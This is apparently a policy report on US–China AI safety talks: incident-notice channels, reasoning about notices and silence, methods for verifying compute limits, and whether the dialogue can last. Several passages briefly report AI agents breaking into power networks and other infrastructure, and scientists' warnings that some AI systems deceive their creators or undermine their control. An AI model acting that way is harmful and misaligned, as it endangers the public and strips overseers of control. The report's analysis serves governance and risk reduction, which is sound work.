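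The channel therefore also needs a form for questions. A government that detects an intrusion could send the network addresses involved and ask whether any of the other country's developers recognised them. American officials could then have asked OpenAI and its competitors to search their records, perhaps days before OpenAI would have made the connection itself. An early question would at least start the search for an answer, but it would not solve a problem that Christopher LaRoche raised in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He wrote, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack "was not underway".

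### How much a notice can change a government's mind

Suppose China detects an American AI agent in one of its power networks. Based on past experience, Chinese analysts think there is a 20 per cent chance that the intrusion is deliberate. They also believe that Washington sends notice after 80 per cent of accidents, and after 20 per cent of attacks to disguise them as accidents.

Out of 100 such intrusions, 80 would be accidents and 20 would be attacks. Washington would send notice after 64 of the accidents and four of the attacks. If China receives a notice, the chance that the intrusion was an attack is 4 in 68, or about 6 per cent. If it receives none, the remaining possibilities are 16 accidents and 16 attacks, so the chance rises to 50 per cent.

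Notice is evidence of an accident only because Washington is more likely to send it after an accident than after an attack. If Washington sent notice equally often in both cases, the estimated chance of an attack would stay at 20 per cent whether or not notice arrived.

Weak reporting at home reduces the value of the channel in the same way. Suppose American developers discover or report so few accidents that Washington can send notice of only 30 per cent of them. A notice would then lower the estimated chance of an attack to about 14 per cent (4 in 28), and silence would raise it only slightly, to 22 per cent (16 in 72). Chinese analysts who still assumed notice of 80 per cent of accidents would dangerously misread silence as a 50 per cent chance of attack. Each government therefore needs a realistic idea of how much the other knows about its own companies.

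### False notices, unclear authorship and silence by habit

A government could send a false notice to cover an attack. If Washington did this after half of its attacks instead of a fifth, a notice would lower the chance of an attack only to about 14 per cent (10 in 74). If it did so after 80 per cent of them, a notice would not change the chance at all. The best protection is to require details that an attacker would not want to reveal. Once Chinese engineers have the agent's network addresses and the time it entered, they can block it and check whether the activity stops. An attacker could still reveal one part of an operation to protect another, so the engineers should keep looking for other parts.

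Authorship is harder to deal with. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and use it in an attack, and Beijing may not know who did it. Washington could then infer almost nothing from Beijing's silence. A proposal published in Lawfare adds the case of a system from a third country's laboratory that starts trying to gain access to critical infrastructure. The forms should allow a government to say that it does not know who is running a system, or to pass on a warning about someone else's. Such a message would be much less reassuring than a developer's confirmation that it had stopped its own agent, but it would give the other side something to investigate.

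The most serious objection to a new channel is based on the record of unanswered calls. If a government goes quiet in every crisis, its rival cannot tell from the silence whether it is responsible, and a new channel may only add another silence to misread. Karson and Koh propose using the channel regularly, because officials who exchange routine messages every week would notice if the messages stopped. War on the Rocks similarly argues that departures from expected behaviour can serve as an early warning.

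Regular use might not have kept the lines open in August 2022, when Beijing wanted to show its anger over Taiwan. Karson and Koh hope that civilian agencies would be less exposed to such disputes than military ones. The historical evidence for this is weak, since two navies ran the yearly review that continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of the airliner. Both navies wanted those meetings to continue, and the Soviet one gained prestige from them. It is not yet clear that any Chinese or American agency would have a similar stake in the AI channel.

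## Verification: checking promises about AI development

Most promises about AI development are harder to check than a notice of an AI incident, which a government can test by blocking the intruding agent and seeing whether the activity stops. Two training runs can use the same number of chips in identical buildings when only one breaks an agreement.

### Four kinds of promise

The evidence a checker needs depends on what the other government has promised.

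- **Sites and chips.** A government might promise to declare every site with more than 10,000 advanced chips. The checker would have to confirm the declared sites and search for others.
- **The work the chips do.** A government might promise that no training run will exceed a set number of operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement of this kind, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training.
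- **Test results.** A developer might claim that a model scored below an agreed danger level. The checker would need to know that the company released the same model it tested, and that the test was good enough to reveal the danger. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), evaluating what frontier models can do remains a difficult problem.
- **Conduct.** Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in November 2026 to keep humans involved in military decisions. A checker has nothing to count in this case.

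*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification into four checks. The checks cover only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips working for several months. Each country first declares its large computing sites and the work they do. The verifier then checks whether the declared work took place, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared sites also did other work, and whether the country left any sites off its list.

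A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of catching undeclared work at a known site but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden one, the whole system has about a 30 per cent chance of catching that government. Declarations alone provide much less assurance. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that American, European and Chinese rules all require developers to report on their own systems, and that such reports do not replace outside oversight.

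Verifying that a model is safe is harder than verifying how many operations a developer used to train it. Even if inspectors could prove that the number was below the limit, the model might still be unsafe.

### Why inspection can make an agreement impossible

Rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons, usually, it is thought, because each fears the other will cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this explanation is incomplete, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect, and tries to explain why states so often refuse.

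Monitoring under an agreement must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side gains a large military advantage. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

In their model, one state can arm in secret while another monitors it. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the monitor still notices it with probability *τ*. The two states together save *S* by avoiding an arms race, and the monitor can offer up to that amount as a reward for compliance. New weapons would improve the cheater's position by *G*. Leaving out a small discount for future gains, an agreement can hold only if

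[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the reward the cheater expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain. Suppose an attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time and costs 1 unit, the weapons are worth 60 and the agreement saves 20. Cheating then has an expected gain of 5, and the agreement can hold only if the monitor has at least a 17 per cent chance of noticing a failed attempt. If satellites and spies give it only a 10 per cent chance, the monitor will want inspectors.

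Suppose inspectors would raise the chance of detecting a violation to 50 per cent but would also find weaknesses in the inspected state's defences. If the monitoring state could gain more by exploiting those weaknesses than by keeping the agreement, it would break the agreement. The inspected state can foresee this and will keep the inspectors out. In the worst case, any level of access that would reassure the monitoring state would leave the inspected state too exposed.

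Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three cases. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The great powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could track reliably. The Cold War limits that each side could check from outside fit the same pattern.

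Other scholars blame domestic politics, arguing that hawks can always demand more inspections than a rival will accept. Coe and Vaynman reply that such demands would do little harm if inspections did not endanger the inspected state. In a later book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role. She finds that uncertainty caused by social unrest or a change of leader can lead rivals to make agreements. States that already expected deception then tend to take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

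For AI, the trade-off depends partly on how easily a checker can separate permitted work from forbidden work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies this problem for technologies with both civilian and military uses. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* uses that study to place AI between two extremes: a missile silo, which is large, fixed and easy to recognise, and a fermenter, which might produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, often in a factory full of trade secrets. A large AI site is as visible as a silo, but the same chips may serve commercial customers, scientists and intelligence agencies.

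A monitor who checked the size of one training run might also learn how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks were and which sites did secret work. Even a series of simple pass results could reveal how often a laboratory ran experiments. Better analytical software would help the monitor catch violations, but it would also make these other facts easier to infer, perhaps years later from stored records.

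The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal verification scheme as one that shows compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. War on the Rocks calls the corresponding design requirement "filterability", meaning that the inspected country should be able to confirm what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Nobody has yet shown that a system can meet this requirement against a determined government.

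*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that the secrets are worth less than this debate implies. Employees move between laboratories, companies publish research, and foreign intelligence services can bribe staff or break into networks. On this view, inspectors would learn little that a capable rival could not steal anyway.

This point is fair for commercial secrets but much weaker for military ones, which governments guard more closely and may keep on the same chips. The leading country would also have more to lose from sharing its methods than a country that is trailing.

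### Evidence from outside the site

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts the methods by how much cooperation they need from the country under suspicion. Satellite images and electricity data need little or none, and work best for detecting very large training runs.

Suppose two governments agree to declare any training run above 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and a company carries out a run of that size in 100 days. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the rated speed of an Nvidia H100. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, so the run needs about 145,000 chips. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site needs about 200 megawatts.

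A site of that size needs large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, all visible in satellite images. Most existing sites are smaller. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, would take about 180 days to complete the same run.

Now suppose that each year developers need only a third as many operations as the year before to get the same result. Two years later, the company could train an equally capable model with a ninth of the operations, or about 5.6 × 10²⁵. The run would need about 16,000 chips and 22 megawatts, and Huawei could do it on a fifth of the chips at its site. The agreement would no longer require anyone to declare a run that small.

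The rate of improvement in this example is an assumption, and the true rate is hard to measure. But Baker and colleagues expect violations to become easier over time, as factories make more and faster chips and developers use them more efficiently. They doubt that any agreement could indefinitely prevent violations that use a fixed amount of computing power. Inspectors could instead monitor the newest and largest models, giving governments time to understand new dangers and prepare defences before smaller developers catch up.

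Lowering the threshold each year would keep the same models under the agreement but bring in many more sites. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, plan for an even harder case, in which developers can spread a large run across several small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so that there is no single large site to find by satellite.

### Chip registers and location checks

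A register of chips would help with smaller sites. Choussat and Khoja suggest that the leading chip producers hand over records of what they made and sold. Inspectors would compare these with the chips each country had declared. If the records showed a million chips in a country that had declared only 960,000, the missing 40,000 would be more than enough for the smaller run in the example above.

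Such a register would start with a large gap in China, because sellers' records would not show where chips smuggled into the country are now. To fill it, Beijing would have to declare chips that had reached China in breach of American law, which it would be very unlikely to do unless Washington first promised not to use the list for enforcement. Huawei would also have to disclose its own chip production, which American officials are keen to know.

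*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys ways to track and inspect chips, but does not cover ordinary processors or consumer graphics cards. It also leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes, so a method it describes as feasible may still be unacceptable to a government.

Once a chip is on the register, a checker can confirm roughly where it is by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the area, but the method does not show what the chip is doing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates the method as non-invasive and possible with existing technology, though exporters do not yet use it.

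### Evidence from the chips and their cables

Some chips can produce evidence about the computations they run. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which can keep records and sign them with a secret key. Another feature, confidential computing, seals off a program and its data even from the machine's owner. An American evaluator could load test questions into such a sealed program, and a Chinese developer could load its model. Both could read the program beforehand, and it would output only a pass or a fail.

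Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that works on private computing. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of confidential computing, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. A rival government would have the chips in its own buildings and years to try.

Trust in the supplier is another difficulty. China would have to believe that an American chip was not secretly sending information to Washington, and the United States would have to believe that a Huawei chip was reporting accurately.

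Engineers could avoid part of this problem by attaching separate devices that both countries had examined. During training, thousands of chips exchange data, and a network tap can record that traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures a cluster's traffic for later checking, but the gateway is so far only a schematic design. Simple sensors could also measure a site's electricity use. If the declared work accounted for only 90 per cent of the computing implied by the power readings, the owner would have to explain the rest.

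### Re-running part of the training

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check a training run without repeating all of it. Many later proposals build on his design, which has three parts.

First, software in each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights that an inspector can later retrieve. Second, the developer keeps enough information about the training run to show how it produced those weights. Third, governments monitor the chip supply so that nobody can build up a large untracked stock.

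An inspector can test the developer's records by choosing a short segment of the training run and having a trusted computer repeat it. The computer starts from the recorded weights at the beginning of the segment, follows the declared training steps on the declared data and compares the result with the recorded weights at the end. If the two differ by more than small computing errors can explain, the records are wrong.

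Re-running one per cent of the training in the earlier example would take about 1,450 chips for 100 days, so the two governments would need a sizeable computing site that neither could tamper with. Researchers also still need reliable ways to detect false records designed to pass the test.

Sampling keeps the number of checks manageable. Suppose 5 per cent of a site's chips are doing forbidden work. An inspector who examines 60 chips at random has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that is doing forbidden work (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The same sample size works for a site with 16,000 chips or 145,000. At the larger site, 5 per cent would be about 7,000 chips, which could complete 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. To have the same chance of catching misuse of 1 per cent of the chips, the inspector would need to examine about 300.

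This calculation assumes that the inspector always recognises misuse. If each check detected it only half the time, the chance of catching it by checking 60 chips would fall to 78 per cent. False alarms are also a problem. If one check in 100 wrongly indicated misuse, a site with no misuse would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 60 checks.

The checker should therefore respond to a single alarm by asking questions before making accusations. Baker and colleagues suggest that the checker first ask for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation or demand closer monitoring of one site. Temporary shutdowns and partial penalties would come later. This work would be familiar to a body like the Standing Consultative Commission, which handled ambiguous evidence about missiles.

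### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Choussat and Khoja argue that governments do not need to wait for any of these inventions. Under their plan, which they call whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, computer code and records of chip use. They could question employees and use AI agents to search the records for signs of a violation.

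These inspectors could check promises that can't be verified with power meters and chip counts. For example, they could see whether AI systems were designing new models on their own, or which skills a company was training a model to improve. AI companies already collect much of the necessary information for their own use. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, though not evaluators from a rival government.

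The plan is technically simple, but it requires each country to reveal almost everything. Choussat and Khoja compare it to American and Russian inspectors counting warheads by hand. Those inspectors counted covered objects and learned little about their design, whereas inspectors who read a laboratory's code can learn its methods and take them back to their own country. Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests that governments would accept such access only if they feared uncontrolled AI more than they feared each other.

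Whistleblowing also requires no new technology. Baker and colleagues rate reporting programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but do not know how effective they would be. Their effectiveness depends heavily on how many people know about a violation. If 200 employees knew and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there would be an 87 per cent chance of at least one report. If only 20 knew, the chance would be 18 per cent. Employees who know about a secret project are also likely to be unusually loyal, so the real figures could be lower.

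A Chinese engineer who reported a secret government project to Washington could expect to be treated as a spy, and an American who reported one to Beijing would face a similar risk. A confidential reporting programme limited to a narrow list of violations might offer some protection, but only if both governments had agreed to it and kept their word. Inspectors could also interview staff, and intelligence agencies could look for evidence independently.

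### Which methods are ready

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers. One is security features in the chips, two use outside devices (network taps and sensors), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies). Each layer could in principle carry out all four checks, so a government could rely on several at once, and the failure of one would not hide a violation.

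The table combines their assessment with those of the other surveys and the current trials.

| Method | What it can show | What the inspected side reveals | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and power data | Large sites and their rough capacity | Little beyond what is already visible | Usable now |
| Chip register | Who holds how many chips | Size and location of its computing power | Feasible, but needs sellers' records and honest declarations |
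| Delay measurements | Roughly where a chip is | Little | Existing technology, not yet in use for exports |
| Security features in chips | Which programs and models ran | Little, if nobody breaks them | Years away for use between rivals |
| Network taps and sensors | Whether declared work matches traffic and power | Little, if both sides trust the device | Early pilots |
| Re-running segments | Whether training happened as declared | Model and data, inside a trusted site | Early pilots, with unsolved research problems |
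| Inspectors with full access | Almost any activity at a known site | Almost everything | Technically usable now |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation an employee knows about | Only what the employee reports | Usable now, with uncertain results |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and finds that most of the highly feasible ones help with monitoring or administrative enforcement. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips and proof of how a developer trained a model, are still in research and development.

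Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about the next few years. In 2025 they judged that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. Their proposal includes special hardware in data centres and a site verified by both sides, where sealed programs could process secret information.

The five-year estimate assumes an effort that had barely begun by late 2026. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot, which combines network taps with repeated computations on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team there tries to defeat the methods, controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. Both companies have an interest in the success of the technology they build,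 so Lucid's arrangement is a useful safeguard.

These surveys differ from Choussat and Khoja mainly on secrecy. Two governments could check many limits now if they were willing to open their laboratories to each other. If they insist on protecting their models and data, they will have to wait for equipment that neither can secretly manipulate.

### What would remain unchecked

Undeclared sites are the most obvious gap in verification. Inspectors can randomly sample only the chips they know about, and hidden sites matter more as dangerous models require fewer chips. Countries outside the agreement could also rent computing power to a member.

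Training after the main run is another weakness. Developers usually continue training a finished model to improve its reasoning or teach it to carry out tasks, which can add important abilities while using much less computing power than the original run. A limit on large runs might not apply to this training, and the methods that Baker and colleagues describe do not necessarily cover small-scale work. Inspectors inside a company could notice it, but sensors outside the building probably could not detect it.

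Promises about conduct are the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to improve only from "very limited" to "limited" after five years of work. To prove that an officer had made a decision, a government would have to show a rival the records of a military system in use, and perhaps how the system chose its targets, which few armed forces would agree to do.

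Baptista and Chen reported that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, he argued, the two countries could use identical words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. A definition would let each government write clear orders for its own commanders and recognise an open breach by the other side, although it would not let either check the other's commanders.

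### Joint trials before any promise

American and Chinese experts could start testing verification methods before their governments agree on any limit on AI. In 1988, before the American and Soviet governments had settled how to verify a limit on underground nuclear tests, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. Amodo cites this Joint Verification Experiment as a model for AI.

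Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, also recommend research that both countries can trust. The paper, published on 24 November, has Chinese and Western co-authors. They examine how governments could turn broad safety goals into specific claims that can be checked. They consider three ways of checking these claims, which they note vary in maturity: human oversight, technical proofs and computing infrastructure.

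A first trial could test a narrow claim, such as that one rack of chips ran a particular model and nothing else. If the model were open-weight, neither side would have to reveal a secret. The trial could use H200 chips, which Amodo has in its pilot and China can already buy under licence.

Each country could bring several identical recording devices, and the other country's engineers would take apart a random selection and leave the rest for the trial. The rack's operators would then follow their declaration in some rounds and secretly depart from it in others. The checkers would have to identify the honest rounds without knowing how many there were.

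The two sides would need many test rounds before they could trust the result. If the checkers caught all 20 planted violations, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate was below 1 per cent, they would need to catch about 300 in a row. Even then, a method that worked on one rack might fail at a site with 145,000 chips.

A trial would also teach both teams how to defeat the equipment. They could limit the damage by using designs they expected to replace and by fixing the faults they found. Finding these faults through planted violations would be better than discovering them after the two governments had come to rely on the equipment.

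*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes starting with equipment developed to enforce American export controls, then adapting it for wider agreements. This would produce practical experience without waiting for Beijing to take part. But Chinese engineers would have little reason to trust equipment that Washington had first used to look for smuggled chips in their country. A joint trial, using the same devices and rules on one rack in each country, would give them a better reason to take part.

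## Whether such a dialogue can last

A joint trial of verification equipment would need months of steady contact, and the American–Chinese AI dialogue has had only one confirmed session. The case that the two governments can keep it going rests on five premises:

1. Both governments fear some of the same accidents.
2. They can reduce those accidents by talking, without arming each other.
3. Each government can speak for its developers.
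4. Words carry some information even when nobody can inspect.
5. The talks can survive a crisis over something else.

If each of the five premises had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 33 per cent (0.8⁵). The premises are not really independent, because a government that badly fears an accident will also try harder to keep the talks going, but one weak premise is still enough to put the whole case in doubt.

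### Do both governments fear the same accidents?

Chinese experts with access to the leadership describe much the same dangers as their Western colleagues. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai that humans could lose control of self-improving AI systems. The head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there about AI's misuse for weapons of mass destruction, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter's account of the conference.

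Trump sounds less worried. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", VOA reported. He also said minimal safeguards would be positive, but when a reporter pressed him on what they might be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there were still no concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or worsen a war. Officials will struggle to justify sharing information about a danger they cannot describe. The states share a fear that is still rather general, and they can act on it most easily where the danger comes from terrorists or criminals.

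### Can they talk without arming each other?

The best evidence that talking prevents accidents comes from the American and Soviet navies, whose dangerous encounters became rarer after 1972. Their officers discussed manoeuvres that both crews had seen, whereas AI experts would often be discussing events inside a company's systems that only one side had seen.

Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, call unofficial meetings on AI safety a promising way to reduce large-scale risks. They base their advice to organisers on comparable past events, the literature on unofficial diplomacy, and their own experience. These sources are reasonable evidence about how to run a meeting, but only indirect evidence that a meeting will prevent an accident. The claim that meetings reduce risk is plausible for narrow subjects such as test procedures and containment, but it fails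 for anything close to how developers make models more capable.

### Can each government speak for its developers?

This is the weakest premise, because in both countries the officials who attend the talks do not control all the bodies that would have to act. Much of the leadership of American agencies also changes every four years. Asia Society argues that without agencies that can follow through, an endorsement by the leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". It adds that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety experts, even at conferences that both attended.

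This matters less when a government only wants to warn a rival about an accident, since it then only has to know what its companies know. To promise a limit, it has to be able to stop them from exceeding it. Both governments could be in a position to give such warnings fairly soon if they required companies to report serious incidents. The American government is a long way from being able to enforce a limit, since it relies mostly on companies' consent.

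### What are words worth without inspection?

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong asks whether trust should rest on unproven goodwill or on mechanisms that make deception harder and riskier. The two options are not entirely separate, because some statements are risky to make if they are false.

Suppose Beijing said that its regulators stopped developers from releasing any model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. American evaluators could download the next ten Chinese open-weight models and test them without visiting the developers. If one model failed, Washington would know that the regulators had missed something or that the statement was untrue. Beijing would expect this, so it would have a reason to make the claim only if it was fairly confident. Washington would learn much less from the same statement about unreleased models, which its evaluators could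 not download.

Vague promises carry almost no information. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI has no agreed text, so it is hard to name an action that would clearly contradict it. A dialogue can produce useful information without inspectors if officials make claims specific enough to turn out wrong.

### Linkage

A government that practises linkage may walk out to punish its rival over another dispute, or offer to stay in return for a concession elsewhere. Walking out is tempting because it is a visible protest that requires little sacrifice and is easy to reverse. It is more tempting still if the rival values the talks more than the government does. If Washington wanted the incident channel more than Beijing did, Beijing could gain leverage by threatening to leave it.

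| Talks | Cause of the break | Length of gap | What restarted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| P5 Process, 2017 | Unclear | About two years | China convened a conference |
| American–Russian stability dialogue, 2022 | Invasion of Ukraine | Over four years so far | Nothing; other contacts resumed in 2026 |
| American–Chinese maritime talks, 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Twenty months | Biden and Xi agreed to resume military talks |
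| American–Chinese nuclear consultation, 2024 | Arms sales to Taiwan | About two years at most | Quiet contacts under Trump |
| American–Chinese AI talks, 2024 | Dispute over the agenda, then a new president | Twenty-eight months | Trump and Xi's summit in Beijing |

Disputes over Taiwan caused two of the five breaks, and at least two ended only after leaders stepped in. The breaks are very long compared with the pace of AI development. A twenty-month break would be five times as long as the four-month lag between the best closed and open-weight models.

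Several disputes could cause the next break. An American rule restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported. At the meeting, Xi warned of setbacks if Washington did not "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

Congress could add to the pressure after Republican losses in the midterm elections. In VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, named Taiwan, trade, Chinese investment and human rights as possible subjects of that pressure. She expected Beijing to face more uncertainty, but within limits, because Trump's own preferences would remain influential.

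Suppose a serious quarrel breaks out in 30 per cent of years, and half of those quarrels stop the AI talks. The dialogue then has a 15 per cent chance of breaking off in any year, and a 44 per cent chance of running for five years without a break (0.85⁵). If a better design reduced the share of quarrels that stop the talks to one in four, the five-year chance would rise to 68 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show how much a design could help even if it did nothing to improve relations.

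### What helps international bodies survive

Political scientists have mostly studied survival in formal organisations, which end more often than one might expect. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) reports that 218 of 561 such organisations have ended. Debre and Dijkstra examined 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014 and found only one significant predictor of whether an organisation ended, the size of its secretariat. Organisations with large staffs coped well with outside pressure. They also found that organisations with weaker institutions, or with members who wanted different things, were more likely to be replaced.

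Gowan (2025) summarises Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *What kills international organisations?* as finding that technical agencies such as the Universal Postal Union have better prospects than highly political bodies, and that a big geopolitical shock can destroy an institution that looked robust. An organisation that gets through its first three or four decades intact is usually strong enough to survive later crises. By that measure, the AI dialogue, less than three months old, is in its most dangerous period and will stay there for a long time.

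Survival is also a low standard. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) reports that about half of economic organisations are either dead or "zombies", which still exist but do little. An AI dialogue could become a zombie if it only met once a year to exchange prepared statements.

These findings apply only partly to restricted dialogues. Governments may build large secretariats for organisations they already intend to keep, so a large staff could be a sign of commitment as much as a cause of survival. The P5 Process has lasted without a secretariat. A dialogue between two governments also ends if either one leaves, unlike most international organisations, which can survive the loss of a member.

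### Making the talks harder to abandon

A fixed calendar would be the easiest remedy. The two militaries already have something close to one for their maritime talks. Their officers met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). They have already set topics for 2027, so both sides would have to explain a missed meeting. The two governments announced only a month for the second AI session.

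In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Habit did not protect the maritime talks, which had been held for years when Beijing suspended them in 2022. A schedule of meetings makes a suspension more conspicuous, which discourages a government that wants to avoid blame but appeals to one that wants to be seen protesting.

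**Permanent working-level staff** would have a professional interest in keeping the talks going. A legal adviser, not a minister, opposed postponing the naval review of 1980. The research on secretariats supports this remedy only loosely, because a dozen officials in each capital would not be a large bureaucracy. But they could at least stay in their posts when a minister or president left.

The talks are hard to separate from trade because the same few officials handle both. In his November speech, Bessent discussed AI and then tariff cuts and farm purchases, The Straits Times reported.

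But trade also gives those officials a reason to talk. Bessent and He Lifeng spoke by telephone on 6 November about economic ties, and they have to keep in touch because the truce has an expiry date. An AI dialogue with no connection to trade might get less of their attention. Instead of separating AI from trade, they could give a technical group standing instructions to continue if the trade talks stalled. China and the United States also plan to write an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Leaving the technical group out of that plan would be safer, because a quarrel over Taiwan would directly affect the group if it were included.

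Small early results could give both sides something to lose. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group made this argument about farm trade in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, saying that starting with something easier than AI or chips could build trust. For AI, experts who spoke to VOA suggested exchanging information about recent incidents, safety practices and each side's view of the risks, which Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called "the low-hanging fruit".

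The five nuclear powers' glossary led to nothing further because nobody had to keep using it once it was finished. A monthly test message on the incident channel would be an even smaller achievement, but it would keep the channel in regular use.

### Scientists as a reserve

Scientists sometimes keep talking when their governments stop. The best-known example is the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. In 1962 American and Soviet participants proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations to monitor for underground nuclear tests without foreign staff. Khrushchev offered to accept three on Soviet territory, but the 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground tests. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* links Pugwash to the later conventions on chemical and biological weapons. The conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace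 Prize.

It is hard to say how much of this would have happened anyway. Governments had their own experts, and Soviet scientists needed official approval to attend. That approval made them less independent, but it also meant their ideas could reach people in power.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Noema compares with Pugwash, began in October 2023. Two American-, Canadian- or British-based scientists and two Chinese ones, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, convened the first meeting. According to International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), each of the five meetings so far has produced a joint statement:

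- Near Oxford, in October 2023, the scientists called for coordinated action on safety research and governance.
- In Beijing, in March 2024, they proposed red lines, including a ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, deceive their creators, or help build weapons of mass destruction.
- In Venice, in September 2024, they asked states for emergency agreements and developers for evidence of safety, along with more research on verification.
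- In Shanghai, in July 2025, they warned that some AI systems already showed a tendency to undermine their creators' control.
- In London, in April 2026, they urged states to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse together.

Three of these meetings took place during the twenty-eight months when the two governments held no session on AI, which is good evidence that unofficial talks can continue through a lapse. The evidence that they would survive an open crisis is weaker, because the lapse did not result from a quarrel over Taiwan, and Beijing could refuse to let its scientists travel.

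The scientists also presented their statements to senior Chinese officials after the series' meetings in Beijing and Shanghai. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), was among those who signed the red lines. His signature did not bind the company, and the signatories had no way to check whether its later models complied with them.

Claims that the statements influence governments need some caution. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Zhang Ya-Qin said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference for policy, but he is one of the founders. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* also finds that such statements have informed later official negotiations. The Venice text, International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, recommended incident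 reporting two years before Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel, but the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 probably did more to persuade them.

Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that dialogue between scientists can make the subject less political and build a shared understanding of the science. Unofficial talks can therefore serve as a fallback that keeps people in touch and ideas circulating. They cannot replace an incident channel, because a professor has no authority to tell another government what an American or Chinese company's AI agent has done.

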